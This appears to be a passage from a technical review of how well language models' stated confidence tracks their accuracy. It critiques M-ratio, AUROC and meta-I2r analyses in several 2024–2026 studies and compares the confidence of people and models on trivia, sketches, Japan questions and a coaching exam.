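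*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examines which behaviours in a model's reasoning text are associated with correct answers. Well-calibrated confidence had one of the strongest associations. On tests with images, answers were correct 98.8% of the time when the reasoning showed it. The association also held among different responses to the same question, so it is not only due to some questions being easier. But models trained to reason showed this behaviour no more often than ordinary models.

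The link may be partly circular, because if a judge counts confidence as calibrated only when it seems justified, a confident wrong answer will rarely qualify. Merely admitting uncertainty had almost no relationship with correctness in the reasoning models and a slightly negative one in the others, so training a model to write "I'm not sure" more often might not help people find its mistakes.

### M-ratios on two-way tasks

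In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) used the M-ratio to estimate how much of the available information a model uses when it rates its confidence, which calibration error does not show. Their tasks had two kinds of stimulus and two possible answers, as the M-ratio requires. They also tested how models respond to risk.

The three models tested were GPT-5 at its default medium level of reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with reasoning turned off, and Mistral-Medium-2508. In the first task, a model judged whether the sentiment of a sentence or fragment was positive or negative; in the second, whether a sentence came from speech or writing; and in the third, whether the word "the" had been deleted from a sentence. The model rated its confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply as its answer, and each sentence began a new conversation.

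Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the sentiment task and 10,000 in each of the others. The sentiment task needed more sentences because the models made so few mistakes, and estimating meta-d′ requires mistakes. Servajean and Servajean fitted meta-d′ with Fleming's Bayesian model, using d′ values based on the answers themselves.

| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
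| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| "The" deleted or not | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios and their 95% intervals are below 1. The highest is Mistral's 0.90 on sentiment, with an interval from 0.86 to 0.93. The models' confidence therefore contained information about their mistakes, but less than an ideal observer's would have.

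The M-ratios of GPT-5 and DeepSeek hardly changed between tasks. Mistral's was 0.13 lower on the speech-or-writing task than on the sentiment task, and 0.20 lower on the deleted-word task. A good result on one task therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on another. GPT-5 was the only model that reasoned before answering, so the study cannot show whether its consistently high M-ratio comes from reasoning or from some other difference between the models.

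Some of the shortfall below 1 could come from the measure itself. In Guggenmos's simulations with noisy ratings, the M-ratio declined slowly once d′ rose above about 2, and seven of the nine values of d′ here are higher than that. But the sentences varied in difficulty, which tends to raise the M-ratio, and it is unclear which effect is larger. The differences between models on the same task are more reliable, at least for sentiment, where all three models had nearly the same d′.

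### Opposite rankings by AUROC and M-ratio

AUROC closely follows d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9 across the nine cases. On the deleted-word task, GPT-5's AUROC is 0.77 and the other two models' are below 0.60, but GPT-5's d′ is also more than twice theirs, so the AUROC gap may overstate the difference in metacognition. The gap in M-ratio is smaller, and Servajean and Servajean could not establish that it was large enough to matter in practice.

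In one comparison, M-ratio and AUROC give opposite rankings. Mistral on speech or writing has a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek on sentiment (0.77 versus 0.69) but a lower AUROC (0.67 versus 0.80). Both differences are statistically significant.

The reversal comes from dividing meta-d′ by d′. DeepSeek's meta-d′ is 2.25 on sentiment, compared with Mistral's 1.77 on speech or writing, so DeepSeek's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones better. But DeepSeek's d′ is 3.24, or about 94% correct, whereas Mistral's is 2.30, or about 87%. DeepSeek had much better evidence for judging its answers but used a smaller share of it.

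How the models used the rating scale probably widened the gap in AUROC. Outside the sentiment task, Mistral used essentially only two of the five confidence levels, so many right and wrong answers had the same rating, which lowers AUROC. Meta-d′ depends on where the model's cut-offs lie and on the assumption of two bell curves, and it can be fairly high even when most ratings are the same.

On the deleted-word task, Mistral's M-ratio of 0.69 suggests that its confidence reflected a good part of the available evidence, but its AUROC of 0.55 is barely above chance. Its ratings would therefore be little help to someone deciding which answers to check. The AUROC is the relevant measure for that purpose because it describes the ratings as the user receives them. The M-ratio is more useful for testing whether a model's confidence is worse than its performance on the task would allow.

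On sentiment, answers that DeepSeek or Mistral rated 1 were right less than half the time, so a user would have done better to reverse them. Each model gave this rating to less than 2% of its answers.

### Why the M-ratio fails on open-ended questions

Most questions that people ask language models are open-ended. Cacioli studied 224,000 answers to such questions from Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and two versions of Llama 3 8B, and has since made two major corrections to the results. These are all small open models from 2024, so the figures are out of date, but the corrections remain relevant because the same mistakes could affect studies of any model.

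Cacioli tested each model at seven temperatures on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. The measure of confidence was the length-normalised log-probability of the model's answer. Cacioli originally calculated M-ratios from this measure but withdrew them in the first correction.

Calculating an M-ratio requires a task with two kinds of stimulus and two possible responses. An open-ended question such as "What is the largest lake in Japan?" does not fit this format. A researcher can still calculate an M-ratio by treating correct and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus, and high and low confidence as the two responses. But d′ then measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, which is what meta-d′ was supposed to measure, and no longer measures how well the model answers questions.

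In the earlier table of 100 answers, d′ depends on the threshold. A threshold of 90% confidence gave a hit rate of 0.64 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, for a d′ of 1.21. A threshold of 70% gave rates of 0.86 and 0.50, for a d′ of 1.07. Both figures measure the same separation at different points on one curve. If confidence in correct and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, every threshold would give the same d′, and the ratio of any two would be 1.

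The forced M-ratio therefore stays close to 1 however good or bad the model's confidence is, and varies only because of random error and the unequal widths of the bell curves. To check this, Cacioli compared the M-ratios with the relative widths of the curves and found a rank correlation of 0.95, so the ranking of models by M-ratio reflected the shape of their confidence distributions.

Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with meta-I2r, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. This reversed the reported relationship between efficiency and accuracy. But in these data, meta-I2r ranks the four models in the same order as the AUROC, so the AUROC would have led to the same conclusions.

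### The quantisation study

Quantisation stores a model's internal numbers less precisely to save memory. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested a quantised version and a 16-bit version of Llama 3 8B on the same 3,000 TriviaQA questions. The M-ratio for arts and literature was 0.61 in the quantised version and 1.54 in the 16-bit version, while the M-ratio for geography fell from 1.21 to 0.80. Across four subjects, the rank correlation between the two versions' M-ratios was zero. The subjects ranked in the same order by AUROC in both versions.

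These M-ratios almost certainly have the same flaw. The questions are open-ended, and the analysis divided log-probabilities into eight bins, as in the abandoned approach. The d′ values are also far too low to describe how often the model was right. The 16-bit version of the model answered 70% of science questions correctly, which would mean a d′ of about 1.0 on a balanced two-way task. The study reports 0.46, close to the 0.52 implied by the AUROC of 0.64 for two bell curves of equal width. The d′ therefore appears to measure how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

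If so, the ratios should be close to 1, yet they run from 0.47 to 1.54 for the untrained model. Random error could explain much of this. Each subject had 581 to 956 questions, and the standard error of each d′ is roughly 0.1 by a standard approximation. That is large relative to d′ values of only about 0.4 to 0.9, and dividing by d′ magnifies the error. The model also chose its words partly at random, so its answers would have differed between the two runs even without a change in precision.

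The study began as an attempt to improve the model's confidence in its weakest subject, science, chosen because the compressed version had its lowest M-ratio there. Training on science questions doubled the gap in average log-probability between correct and wrong science answers, but meta-d′ did not improve, and none of the four planned hypotheses was supported. Cacioli attributes the failure to diagnosing the model at one precision and testing it at another. A simpler explanation is that the M-ratio was never a sound basis for choosing the subject. Either way, the study's advice to use the AUROC for such a diagnosis is sensible.

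Dai and Wang's M-ratios have the same basic problem, but Servajean and Servajean's do not, because their models actually chose between two options and d′ was calculated from their answers.

### Relabelling answers as correct or incorrect

Servajean and Servajean are more permissive than Cacioli. They say researchers can apply meta-d′ to open-ended questions by relabelling responses as correct or incorrect, although they accept that this may violate the measure's assumptions.

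Relabelling produces two categories without creating a two-way decision. Treating correctness as the stimulus and confidence as the response gives the ratio that Cacioli abandoned. A researcher could instead calculate d′ from the proportion correct, as if every question had offered one right answer and one wrong one. The ratio would then no longer have to be close to 1, but it would depend on a false assumption about guessing.

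On a balanced two-way task, a person who guesses gets half the answers right, so 50% correct means a d′ of zero. But getting half of a set of open-ended questions right usually takes a lot of knowledge. The base version of Llama 3 8B got 47.8% of TriviaQA questions right, which would give it a d′ of about −0.11. Its M-ratio would then be negative, even though its AUROC was 0.85 and its confidence was the most informative of the four models. A model with 51% correct and nearly the same confidence could have a very large positive M-ratio.

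Relabelling is therefore a poor reason to report an M-ratio for open-ended questions. A researcher who needs one can change the task, for example by asking the model to choose between Lake Biwa and another lake. This tests whether the model can recognise the right answer rather than produce it. If producing the answer matters, the AUROC or metacognitive information is a better choice, preferably comparing only models of similar accuracy where possible. Servajean and Servajean advise caution in comparing models of different accuracy when meta-d′ does not apply.

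### A scoring program that missed correct answers

Cacioli's second correction concerns how answers were marked right or wrong, which affects every measure in this report. The original scoring program accepted an answer if its text was identical or very similar to an entry on a list of accepted answers. "Lake Biwa" would pass, but "The largest lake in Japan is Lake Biwa" could fail because of the extra words.

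Human judges checked 1,200 answers and found that the program had marked 53% of one model's correct answers as wrong, and 26% of another's. The rates differed mainly because some models wrote longer answers. Cacioli changed the program to accept any reply that contained an accepted answer as an unbroken run of words. This raised its agreement with the human judges from 0.76 to 0.86, though it wrongly accepted an answer in 1.4% of its decisions. The next table shows how the change affected the TriviaQA results at a temperature of 1.

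| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Meta-I2r before | Meta-I2r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base | 42.8 | 47.8 | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.7 | 56.0 | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3 | 58.4 | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0 | 62.7 | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Before the correction, less accurate models seemed to have more informative confidence, with a rank correlation of −1.00. That perfect ordering depended partly on a difference in accuracy of 0.1 percentage points between Mistral and the Llama 3 base model. After the correction, Mistral fell from first place to third on meta-I2r, and the correlation weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was zero on Natural Questions. With only four models, even −0.80 is weak evidence of a relationship, and Cacioli no longer claims one.

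Random marking errors usually hide a relationship, but these errors were not random, which may explain why they made Mistral's confidence look more informative. If Mistral's longer answers also tended to have lower log-probabilities, its confidence would have helped to predict which answers the program rejected. Part of Mistral's apparent ability to recognise its own mistakes would then have come from a link between answer length and log-probability.

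The corrected marks still contain errors. In a further check of 630 answers from seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the new program rejected were correct. This rate varied between models by a factor of 2.4, so small differences between models remain unreliable.

### Results that survived the corrections

Differences between subjects became clearer after the second correction. Science and technology had the lowest meta-I2r for all four models, from 0.079 for Gemma to 0.256 for the Llama base model. Popular culture had the highest for three of the models, and sport had the highest for Llama 3 Instruct. An average over all subjects would hide these differences from someone who mainly asks about science. The result does not show why science is harder for the models to judge. Science answers might have more possible wordings, which would make log-probability a poorer signal.

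The temperature result also held, with the same exception as before. Raising the temperature reduced the accuracy of all four models, but between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, meta-I2r changed by less than 0.03 for three of them. For these three, lowering the temperature produces more correct answers but does not make it easier to tell from confidence which answers are wrong. The exception was the Llama base model, whose confidence became markedly more informative as accuracy fell.

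The link with the benefits of abstaining became stronger. If a model gives only the half of its answers with the highest log-probability, accuracy rises from 47.8% to 74.0% for the Llama base model and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma. Gemma is still more accurate, but it improves by about 17 points, compared with 26 for Llama. Ranking the four models by meta-I2r gives the same order as ranking them by improvement.

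Some agreement between meta-I2r and the improvement from abstaining is expected, because both are calculated from the same log-probabilities and marks, and both increase when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly. The match shows that meta-I2r measures something useful to a system that can decline to answer, but it is not independent confirmation. If the program still marks one model's long answers wrong too often, the error will affect both numbers.

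## People and language models given the same questions

Studies that give people and language models the same questions have reached different conclusions about whose confidence is more informative. Cash and colleagues found little difference overall. People's confidence was more informative in a later Japanese study, and models' confidence was more informative in a small study of a coaching exam. All three studies asked for a stated number, so their results cannot differ because some used stated confidence and others used token probabilities. Steyvers and Peters suggest that this difference in method often explains conflicting findings about models.

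### Football, films, sketches and trivia

Cash and colleagues ran five studies between November 2023 and March 2025, with paid participants from the website Prolific and the most advanced free chatbots at the time. People and chatbots gave a confidence figure with each answer and estimated their total number of correct answers.

The first two studies were about future events. Over ten weeks, 502 people predicted the winners of American football games, while ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard each made one set of predictions a week. People picked 61% of the winners, ChatGPT 66% and Bard 57%. Confidence was a poor guide to which predictions were correct, with AUROCs of 0.52 for people, 0.55 for ChatGPT and 0.60 for Bard. The day before the 2024 Oscars, 106 people predicted the winners in nine categories, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each made 15 sets of predictions. ChatGPT's AUROC was 0.75,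 clearly higher than the 0.58 for both people and Gemini.

The other three studies concerned things that someone could in principle know. In the sketch-guessing study, 164 people took part and two models each did the task 30 times. For the fourth study, the team wrote trivia questions that a web search would not easily answer, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The fifth used unpublished facts about an unnamed American university, such as whether the women's basketball team had better grades than the men's. In each of the last two studies, 110 people answered the questions once and four models answered them 100 times. The table shows average scores and the AUROC for each group's pooled answers.

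| Task | Respondent | Correct | Predicted before | Estimated after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 0.79 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 0.76 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.74 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| | GPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
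| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 |
| 30 university questions | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 0.52 |
| | GPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 0.54 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 0.58 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 0.52 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 0.54 |

Cash and colleagues compared the AUROC of a model with that of people 28 times, analysing each pairing in two ways. Models did better in 10 comparisons and worse in 4, with no clear difference in the other 14. In 24 comparisons of how far the estimated totals were from the true scores, models did better in 13 and worse in 7.

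People's confidence on the trivia questions did not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones (AUROC 0.50), but they got only 52% right, and guessing would give 50%. At that accuracy, even an ideal judge of their own answers would have an AUROC of only about 0.52 if the questions were equally difficult. The trivia study therefore cannot show whether people are good or bad at judging their answers. The university study cannot either, because people were also close to guessing there. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 73% of the trivia questions right, for which the ideal AUROC is about 0.70. Its AUROC of 0.65 was the highest in the trivia study, but it also had much more knowledge to base its confidence on.

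The sketches allow a better comparison, because people and ChatGPT both recognised about 62% of them. Their AUROCs were also similar, at 0.79 for people and 0.76 for ChatGPT. Some sketches were clearer than others, which probably raised both AUROCs. People and ChatGPT tended to be most confident on the same words (r = 0.88). Gemini's AUROC of 0.74 is much less certain, because Gemini made only about 28 correct guesses in 600.

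### Averages that may be too high

Pooling answers mixes people who use the confidence scale differently. Cash and colleagues therefore also calculated an AUROC for each person or run and averaged the results, but some of these averages look too high. Claude 3.5 Haiku's AUROC on the trivia questions was 0.48 when pooled and 0.57 when averaged over its 100 runs. Runs of the same model should use the scale in much the same way, so pooling them should have made little difference. For the football games, people's AUROC was 0.52 when pooled and 0.62 when averaged.

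The likely cause is a setting in pROC, the program that calculated the AUROCs. By default, pROC checks whether the right or the wrong answers in each set have the higher median confidence and measures the separation in that direction. Someone who happens to be more confident in their wrong answers will then usually score above 0.5 instead of below it. If Cash and colleagues kept this setting, random confidence ratings for 15 football games would give an average AUROC of around 0.6.

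The spread of the football scores fits this explanation. With so few games, chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 0.15 between people, but the actual figure was 0.11. Turning low scores into high ones would narrow the spread.

People had a higher AUROC than a model in four comparisons, all of which come from these averages. Three are on the university questions, where every average was between 0.53 and 0.57, so the setting could have produced the differences. The fourth is on the sketches, where people averaged 0.83 and ChatGPT 0.77, values high enough that the setting would have had little effect. People may therefore have had a small advantage on the one task where their accuracy matched a model's.

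### Estimates before and after the task

In the last three studies, people and models did a short practice round with feedback before they predicted their scores. Gemini recognised about one sketch in 20, so it would usually have got all five practice sketches wrong. It still predicted 10 correct answers out of 20, and after the task it estimated that it had got 14 right.

People's estimates of their sketch scores improved with experience. Their average error fell from 2.95 sketches beforehand to 2.36 afterwards. Their mean estimate hardly changed, so the improvement must have come from individuals moving closer to their own scores. ChatGPT's average error rose from 1.47 to 3.67.

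The results of the last two studies do not clearly support the claim in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's article about the research, that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards. People's estimates did not improve on the trivia questions, and their improvement on the university questions was not quite significant. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates improved in both studies.

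People and Haiku lowered their average estimates after every task. The other models always raised theirs, if only slightly. Whether the change made an estimate more accurate depended on where the estimate started. Sonnet's increase brought its estimate closer to its true score on the trivia questions, where it had been underconfident, but took it past its true score on the university questions. People's estimate for the trivia questions fell from 11.2 to 9.7, further from their true score of 11.5 and below the 11 they could expect from guessing.

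Cash and colleagues suggest that most models failed to learn from doing the task because they lack mnemonic cues, such as the feeling of struggling to remember. A general tendency to become more or less confident after a task would explain the same averages. A better test of learning would be whether estimates made afterwards were higher in runs with higher scores.

### Sixty questions about Japan

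In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026) asked 87 people and GPT-4 about the geography, culture, nature and history of Japan. Each of 20 facts appeared in three formats. For example, participants had to name the largest lake in Japan, say whether it was Lake Biwa, and choose it from four lakes. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100% after each answer. GPT-4 went through the 60 questions 87 times, to match the number of people.

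The study used Dayan's meta-I and meta-I2r under the names meta-J and meta-J2r. Meta-I2r is the share of uncertainty that confidence removes.

| Format | Respondent | Correct | Mean confidence | AUROC | Meta-I (bits) | Meta-I2r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | People | 73% | 72% | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| | GPT-4 | 87% | 95% | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Four options | People | 73% | 70% | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
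| | GPT-4 | 88% | 97% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Open-ended | People | 52% | 56% | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| | GPT-4 | 78% | 93% | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

GPT-4 was more accurate than people in all three formats, but its mean confidence was 8 to 15 points above its accuracy. People's mean confidence was within 4 points of their accuracy. The average AUROC across formats was 0.76 for people and 0.63 for GPT-4. The whole difference comes from the four-option questions, and without them both average about 0.76.

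On the four-option questions, GPT-4 was more confident in its wrong answers (99%) than in its right ones (96%). However, it got only 12% of the 20 questions wrong, or two or three per run. Its score varied by less than one question from run to run, so it probably missed much the same questions each time.

The study's main result could depend on one or two questions about Japan. If GPT-4 got 18 answers right and two wrong, for example, each wrong answer would be in 18 of the 36 pairs that determine the AUROC. If GPT-4 had given one of them its lowest confidence, the AUROC would have been about 0.70 instead of 0.40.

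On two-option questions, GPT-4's confidence removed a larger share of the uncertainty about whether an answer was correct than people's did (a meta-I2r of 0.27, compared with 0.21). Its confidence gave slightly less information in total (meta-I), but GPT-4 made fewer mistakes, so there was less uncertainty to remove (about 0.56 bits, compared with 0.84 for people).

All the meta-I values are probably too high. Yoshizawa and colleagues divided each participant's ratings into high and low at whatever threshold gave the highest meta-I. Even with a fixed threshold, random ratings of 20 answers would produce roughly 0.04 bits, and choosing the best threshold for each person adds to this. GPT-4's 0.05 bits on the four-option questions is therefore hardly distinguishable from zero.

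People and GPT-4 also answered the questions under different conditions. People answered the open questions first, then the two-option questions, then the four-option ones. Before choosing the largest lake from four, for example, they had already seen a question about Lake Biwa. This may be why they did as well with four options as with two, even though guessing is less likely to succeed with four. GPT-4 answered each question separately, so it could not benefit from earlier questions.

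The participants were volunteers who responded to posts on two of the researchers' X accounts, so they may not be typical of the public. They answered in autumn 2023. GPT-4 answered in December 2025, more than two and a half years after its release, when newer models had replaced it for most purposes.

### The folded X-pattern

Yoshizawa and colleagues also applied a test from research on perception. For example, a person might judge whether patches of stripes tilt left or right. When a patch is clear, the evidence is usually far from the boundary between the two answers, so she is usually right and confident. She makes a mistake only if noise carries the evidence across the boundary, and noise seldom carries it far past, so her confidence in the mistake is usually low. When a patch is almost invisible, the evidence is much the same whether she is right or wrong, and so is her confidence.

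On a graph of confidence against clarity, the lines for right and wrong answers therefore start close together. As the patches become clearer, the line for right answers rises and the line for wrong answers falls, forming the shape of an X folded in half.

General-knowledge questions have no physical clarity to measure. Yoshizawa and colleagues instead used the share of people, or of GPT-4's runs, that answered each question correctly, adjusted for guessing:

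discriminability = (share correct − chance) / (1 − chance)

A four-option question that 70% of people get right has a discriminability of (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.60. The questions in each format were then divided into four groups, from least to most discriminable.

People showed only part of the pattern. Their confidence in right answers generally rose as the questions became easier, and their confidence in wrong answers was lower. But their confidence in wrong answers rose again for the easiest questions, where it should have been lowest. GPT-4's confidence separated right and wrong answers less clearly, and differently in each format. The paper's discussion overstates the contrast by describing the pattern as present in people and absent in GPT-4.

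The test also suits knowledge less well than perception, because someone who has confused two lakes can be certain of a wrong answer to an easy question. The easiest questions also produce few wrong answers, especially from GPT-4, so the most important part of the graph has the least data. A missing X is therefore weak evidence about whether people or models monitor their answers.

### Confidence on easy and hard questions

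Yoshizawa and colleagues found that people's average confidence on each question closely followed the share who got it right, with a correlation of 0.83. For GPT-4, the correlation was 0.33, and its confidence stayed above 75% even on questions it never got right.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) used a much larger set of questions. People recruited through Prolific each answered 10 questions from a pool of 2,000. They were right 66% of the time, and their average confidence was 70%. For about a third of their answers, they put their chances of being right at 50%.

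When people were certain, they were about as overconfident as the three most accurate models in the study, but at lower confidence people and these models differed. People's accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point for each point their confidence fell. When they were 50% confident, they were right 54% of the time, so they were slightly underconfident at that level. If the same rate held up to full confidence, they would have been right about 79% of the time when they were certain.

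The models' accuracy fell faster than their confidence, so they became more overconfident as they became less certain. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), which summarises the same research, reports that the models were overconfident by 20 to 60 percentage points. Random error weakens the link between confidence and accuracy, so random error in people's ratings could explain part of the human result. It cannot explain the models' result, because small differences in their confidence corresponded to large differences in accuracy.

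*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) compared GPT-4o with the human data that Moore and Healy published in 2008. The model's confidence changed less with task difficulty than people's did. Its confidence also fell when the prompt contained details such as gender, race or age, although its accuracy stayed the same.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* describes a study by Wen and colleagues that seems to contradict this comparison. Larger models in the study showed a human-like hard-easy effect, while smaller models were always overconfident. But Merkle's proof implies that a model whose confidence never changes can also produce the effect, so the effect is poor evidence that a model judges its answers as people do.

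### The coaching exam

In *Generative AI as a metacognitive agent*, Pavlović, Krstić and colleagues (2024) reported that models outperformed people on every measure of metacognition. Their test imitated an International Coaching Federation exam for coaches. Each question described a situation with a client and asked for the best and the worst of several responses. The study tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but only two people, both of whom had recently passed the official exam.

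The people and the models all chose all 20 best responses. Pavlović and colleagues give sensitivity scores of 1.00 for people and 0.98 for models on this part, but because there were no wrong answers, these scores cannot measure whether confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

The worst responses were much harder to identify. People identified 30% of them and the models 40%. Pavlović and colleagues measured sensitivity as the share of right answers given with high confidence minus the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. It was −0.04 for people and 0.03 for the models, so neither group's confidence helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. However, the models' average confidence was closer to their accuracy. They were overconfident by 21 points on average, compared with 74 for people, and had a Brier score of 0.40, compared with 0.67 (lower is better).

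People cannot have been overconfident by 74 points if they answered 30% correctly, because their average confidence would have been 104%. The models' average of 21 points also combines overconfidence with underconfidence. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus were overconfident by 37 to 64 points, while Llama 3 and Mistral Large were underconfident by 23 and 20 points, respectively.

The answer key may also be a problem. One expert wrote the questions with GPT-4 and decided which responses were best and worst. Two qualified coaches disagreed with most of the expert's choices of the worst response, so those choices may have been debatable. Pavlović and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and say it was too small for statistical tests. The study is not good evidence that people judge their own answers better than models do, or that models do so better than people.

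### Repeated runs and individual people

Eighty-seven runs of GPT-4 are not comparable to a sample of 87 people, because people differ in what they know. In Yoshizawa and colleagues' study, average confidence had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points across people and 1 point across runs of GPT-4. Repeating the same questions gives a precise estimate of how GPT-4 answers them, but very little information about how it would answer other questions.

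The statistical tests treated each run as an individual. For the four-option questions, the difference in AUROC had a p-value of about 10⁻⁵², so GPT-4 would almost certainly do worse again on the same 20 questions. If GPT-4 got two of 20 new questions wrong, the standard error of its AUROC would be roughly 0.22, so the result could be very different.

Cash and colleagues acknowledge that their runs were not independent, but their confidence intervals treat them as if they were. Gemini's AUROC of 0.62 on the trivia questions has a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.64, based on 2,200 answers to only 22 questions. Gemini's score varied by about one question between runs, less than half of what random answers would produce, which suggests that it mostly gave the same answers each time. An AUROC from 22 questions has a standard error of about 0.13.

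A more suitable analysis would treat the model as one individual and compare it with the spread of scores among the people. By Yoshizawa and colleagues' figures, GPT-4's AUROC was 0.2 standard deviations above the human average on two-option questions, 2.8 below it on four-option questions, and 0.25 below it on open questions. GPT-4 was therefore unusual only on the 20 four-option questions.

Testing many models would help, but models may be less independent of one another than people are. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve each problem, yes or no. On tests of factual knowledge, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes.

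Moran and Whiting then looked at problems that one model said it could solve and another said it could not. If these answers reflected each model's own abilities, the model that said yes should usually do better. Its advantage was rarely larger than the two models' overall success rates would predict. A model's confidence tracked another model's performance about as well as it tracked its own. Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but only because models trained to reason tried to solve the problem when asked whether they could.

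The model made some of these judgements before trying the problem. Others came after a correct answer and were about whether the model could have solved the problem without some of the information it had been given. Neither kind shows whether a model can detect a mistake it has just made. The study had no human participants, but the same analysis would be useful with people because it could separate their knowledge of their own abilities from their knowledge of which questions are generally hard.

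### Comparisons with newer models

The newest models in these direct comparisons date from early 2025. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills compared a later model with people in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, but they tested whether probability judgements obeyed the rules of probability, such as the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. A respondent can follow these rules perfectly and still badly misjudge its own accuracy.

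*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) measured confidence in several newer models but had no human group. On 108 medical questions with fixed options, the AUROC was 0.92 for GPT-5, 0.87 for GPT-4.1 nano, 0.79 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.64 for GPT-5 nano. The study could not calculate an AUROC for GPT-5.5, apparently because the questions were too easy for it. The calculation requires at least one wrong answer, and a reliable estimate requires many more.

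Comparing models with people gets harder as the models improve. A current model may make almost no mistakes on general-knowledge questions that people can answer reasonably well. On questions hard enough that the model does make mistakes, most people would have to guess, as they did in Cash and colleagues' trivia study.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison needs far more questions than these studies used. Someone who gets 75% right would have to answer about 500 questions to bring the standard error of the AUROC down to 0.03. Volunteers could answer them over several sessions. Dividing the questions among many people, as *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* did, is easier and works well for calibration, but the 10 answers from each person are too few to measure an individual's sensitivity reliably.

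The people and the model should also have similar accuracy. Servajean and Servajean point out that a difference in sensitivity may otherwise reflect only a difference in accuracy. Researchers could use a pilot study to find questions that both answer correctly about 75% of the time. They should then ask these questions again and measure confidence in the new answers, because pilot scores on questions chosen for their difficulty will be low partly by chance.

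Questions that a model and the public find equally hard may be an odd selection, such as counting problems or poor drawings. Researchers could instead match accuracy by giving each group different questions from the same subject, with easier ones for people. The groups would no longer answer identical questions, but neither would be guessing or making too few mistakes to measure. With two-option questions, researchers could also report the M-ratio, as long as d′ is neither close to zero nor very high.

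The procedure should also be the same for people and models. If people see all the questions in one sitting, the model should see them in one conversation. If the model answers each question separately, different people should answer the different versions of a question, so that nobody gets hints from an earlier one. Both should use the same confidence scale and follow the same rules about looking things up. Researchers should also try several wordings of the prompt, since the wording can change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy.

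The results also depend on which people are tested. Cash and colleagues note that they compared average people with the best models on the market, and that experts might be a fairer match. Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot or a doctor needs a comparison with doctors. A scientist studying how human and machine confidence differ would learn more from a broad sample of people and several independently developed models.

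## Whether stated confidence reflects internal uncertainty

A model's stated confidence shows whether the model monitors its own uncertainty only given further premises, some of which experiments since 2024 have tested. Without them, a model that states about 95% confidence whether its answers are right or wrong might still be monitoring its uncertainty, and stated confidence might be higher for right answers without any such monitoring.

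Monitoring here means that some process in the model registers how likely an answer is to be wrong and influences what the model does next. A system might do this well without being conscious, and people who judge their own answers badly are still conscious. The experiments below measure information and its effects, so they are not evidence about whether models have experiences.

### The argument from flat confidence

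The argument against monitoring runs as follows:

1. A system that monitors its uncertainty lowers its confidence when its answer is more likely to be wrong.
2. The model's stated confidence hardly changes when its answer is more likely to be wrong.
3. Therefore, the model does not monitor its uncertainty.

Yoshizawa and colleagues think GPT-4's nearly constant confidence reflects "structural properties of its outputs rather than genuine internal uncertainty monitoring". They end more cautiously, adding that GPT-4's metacognitive processes may simply differ from people's.

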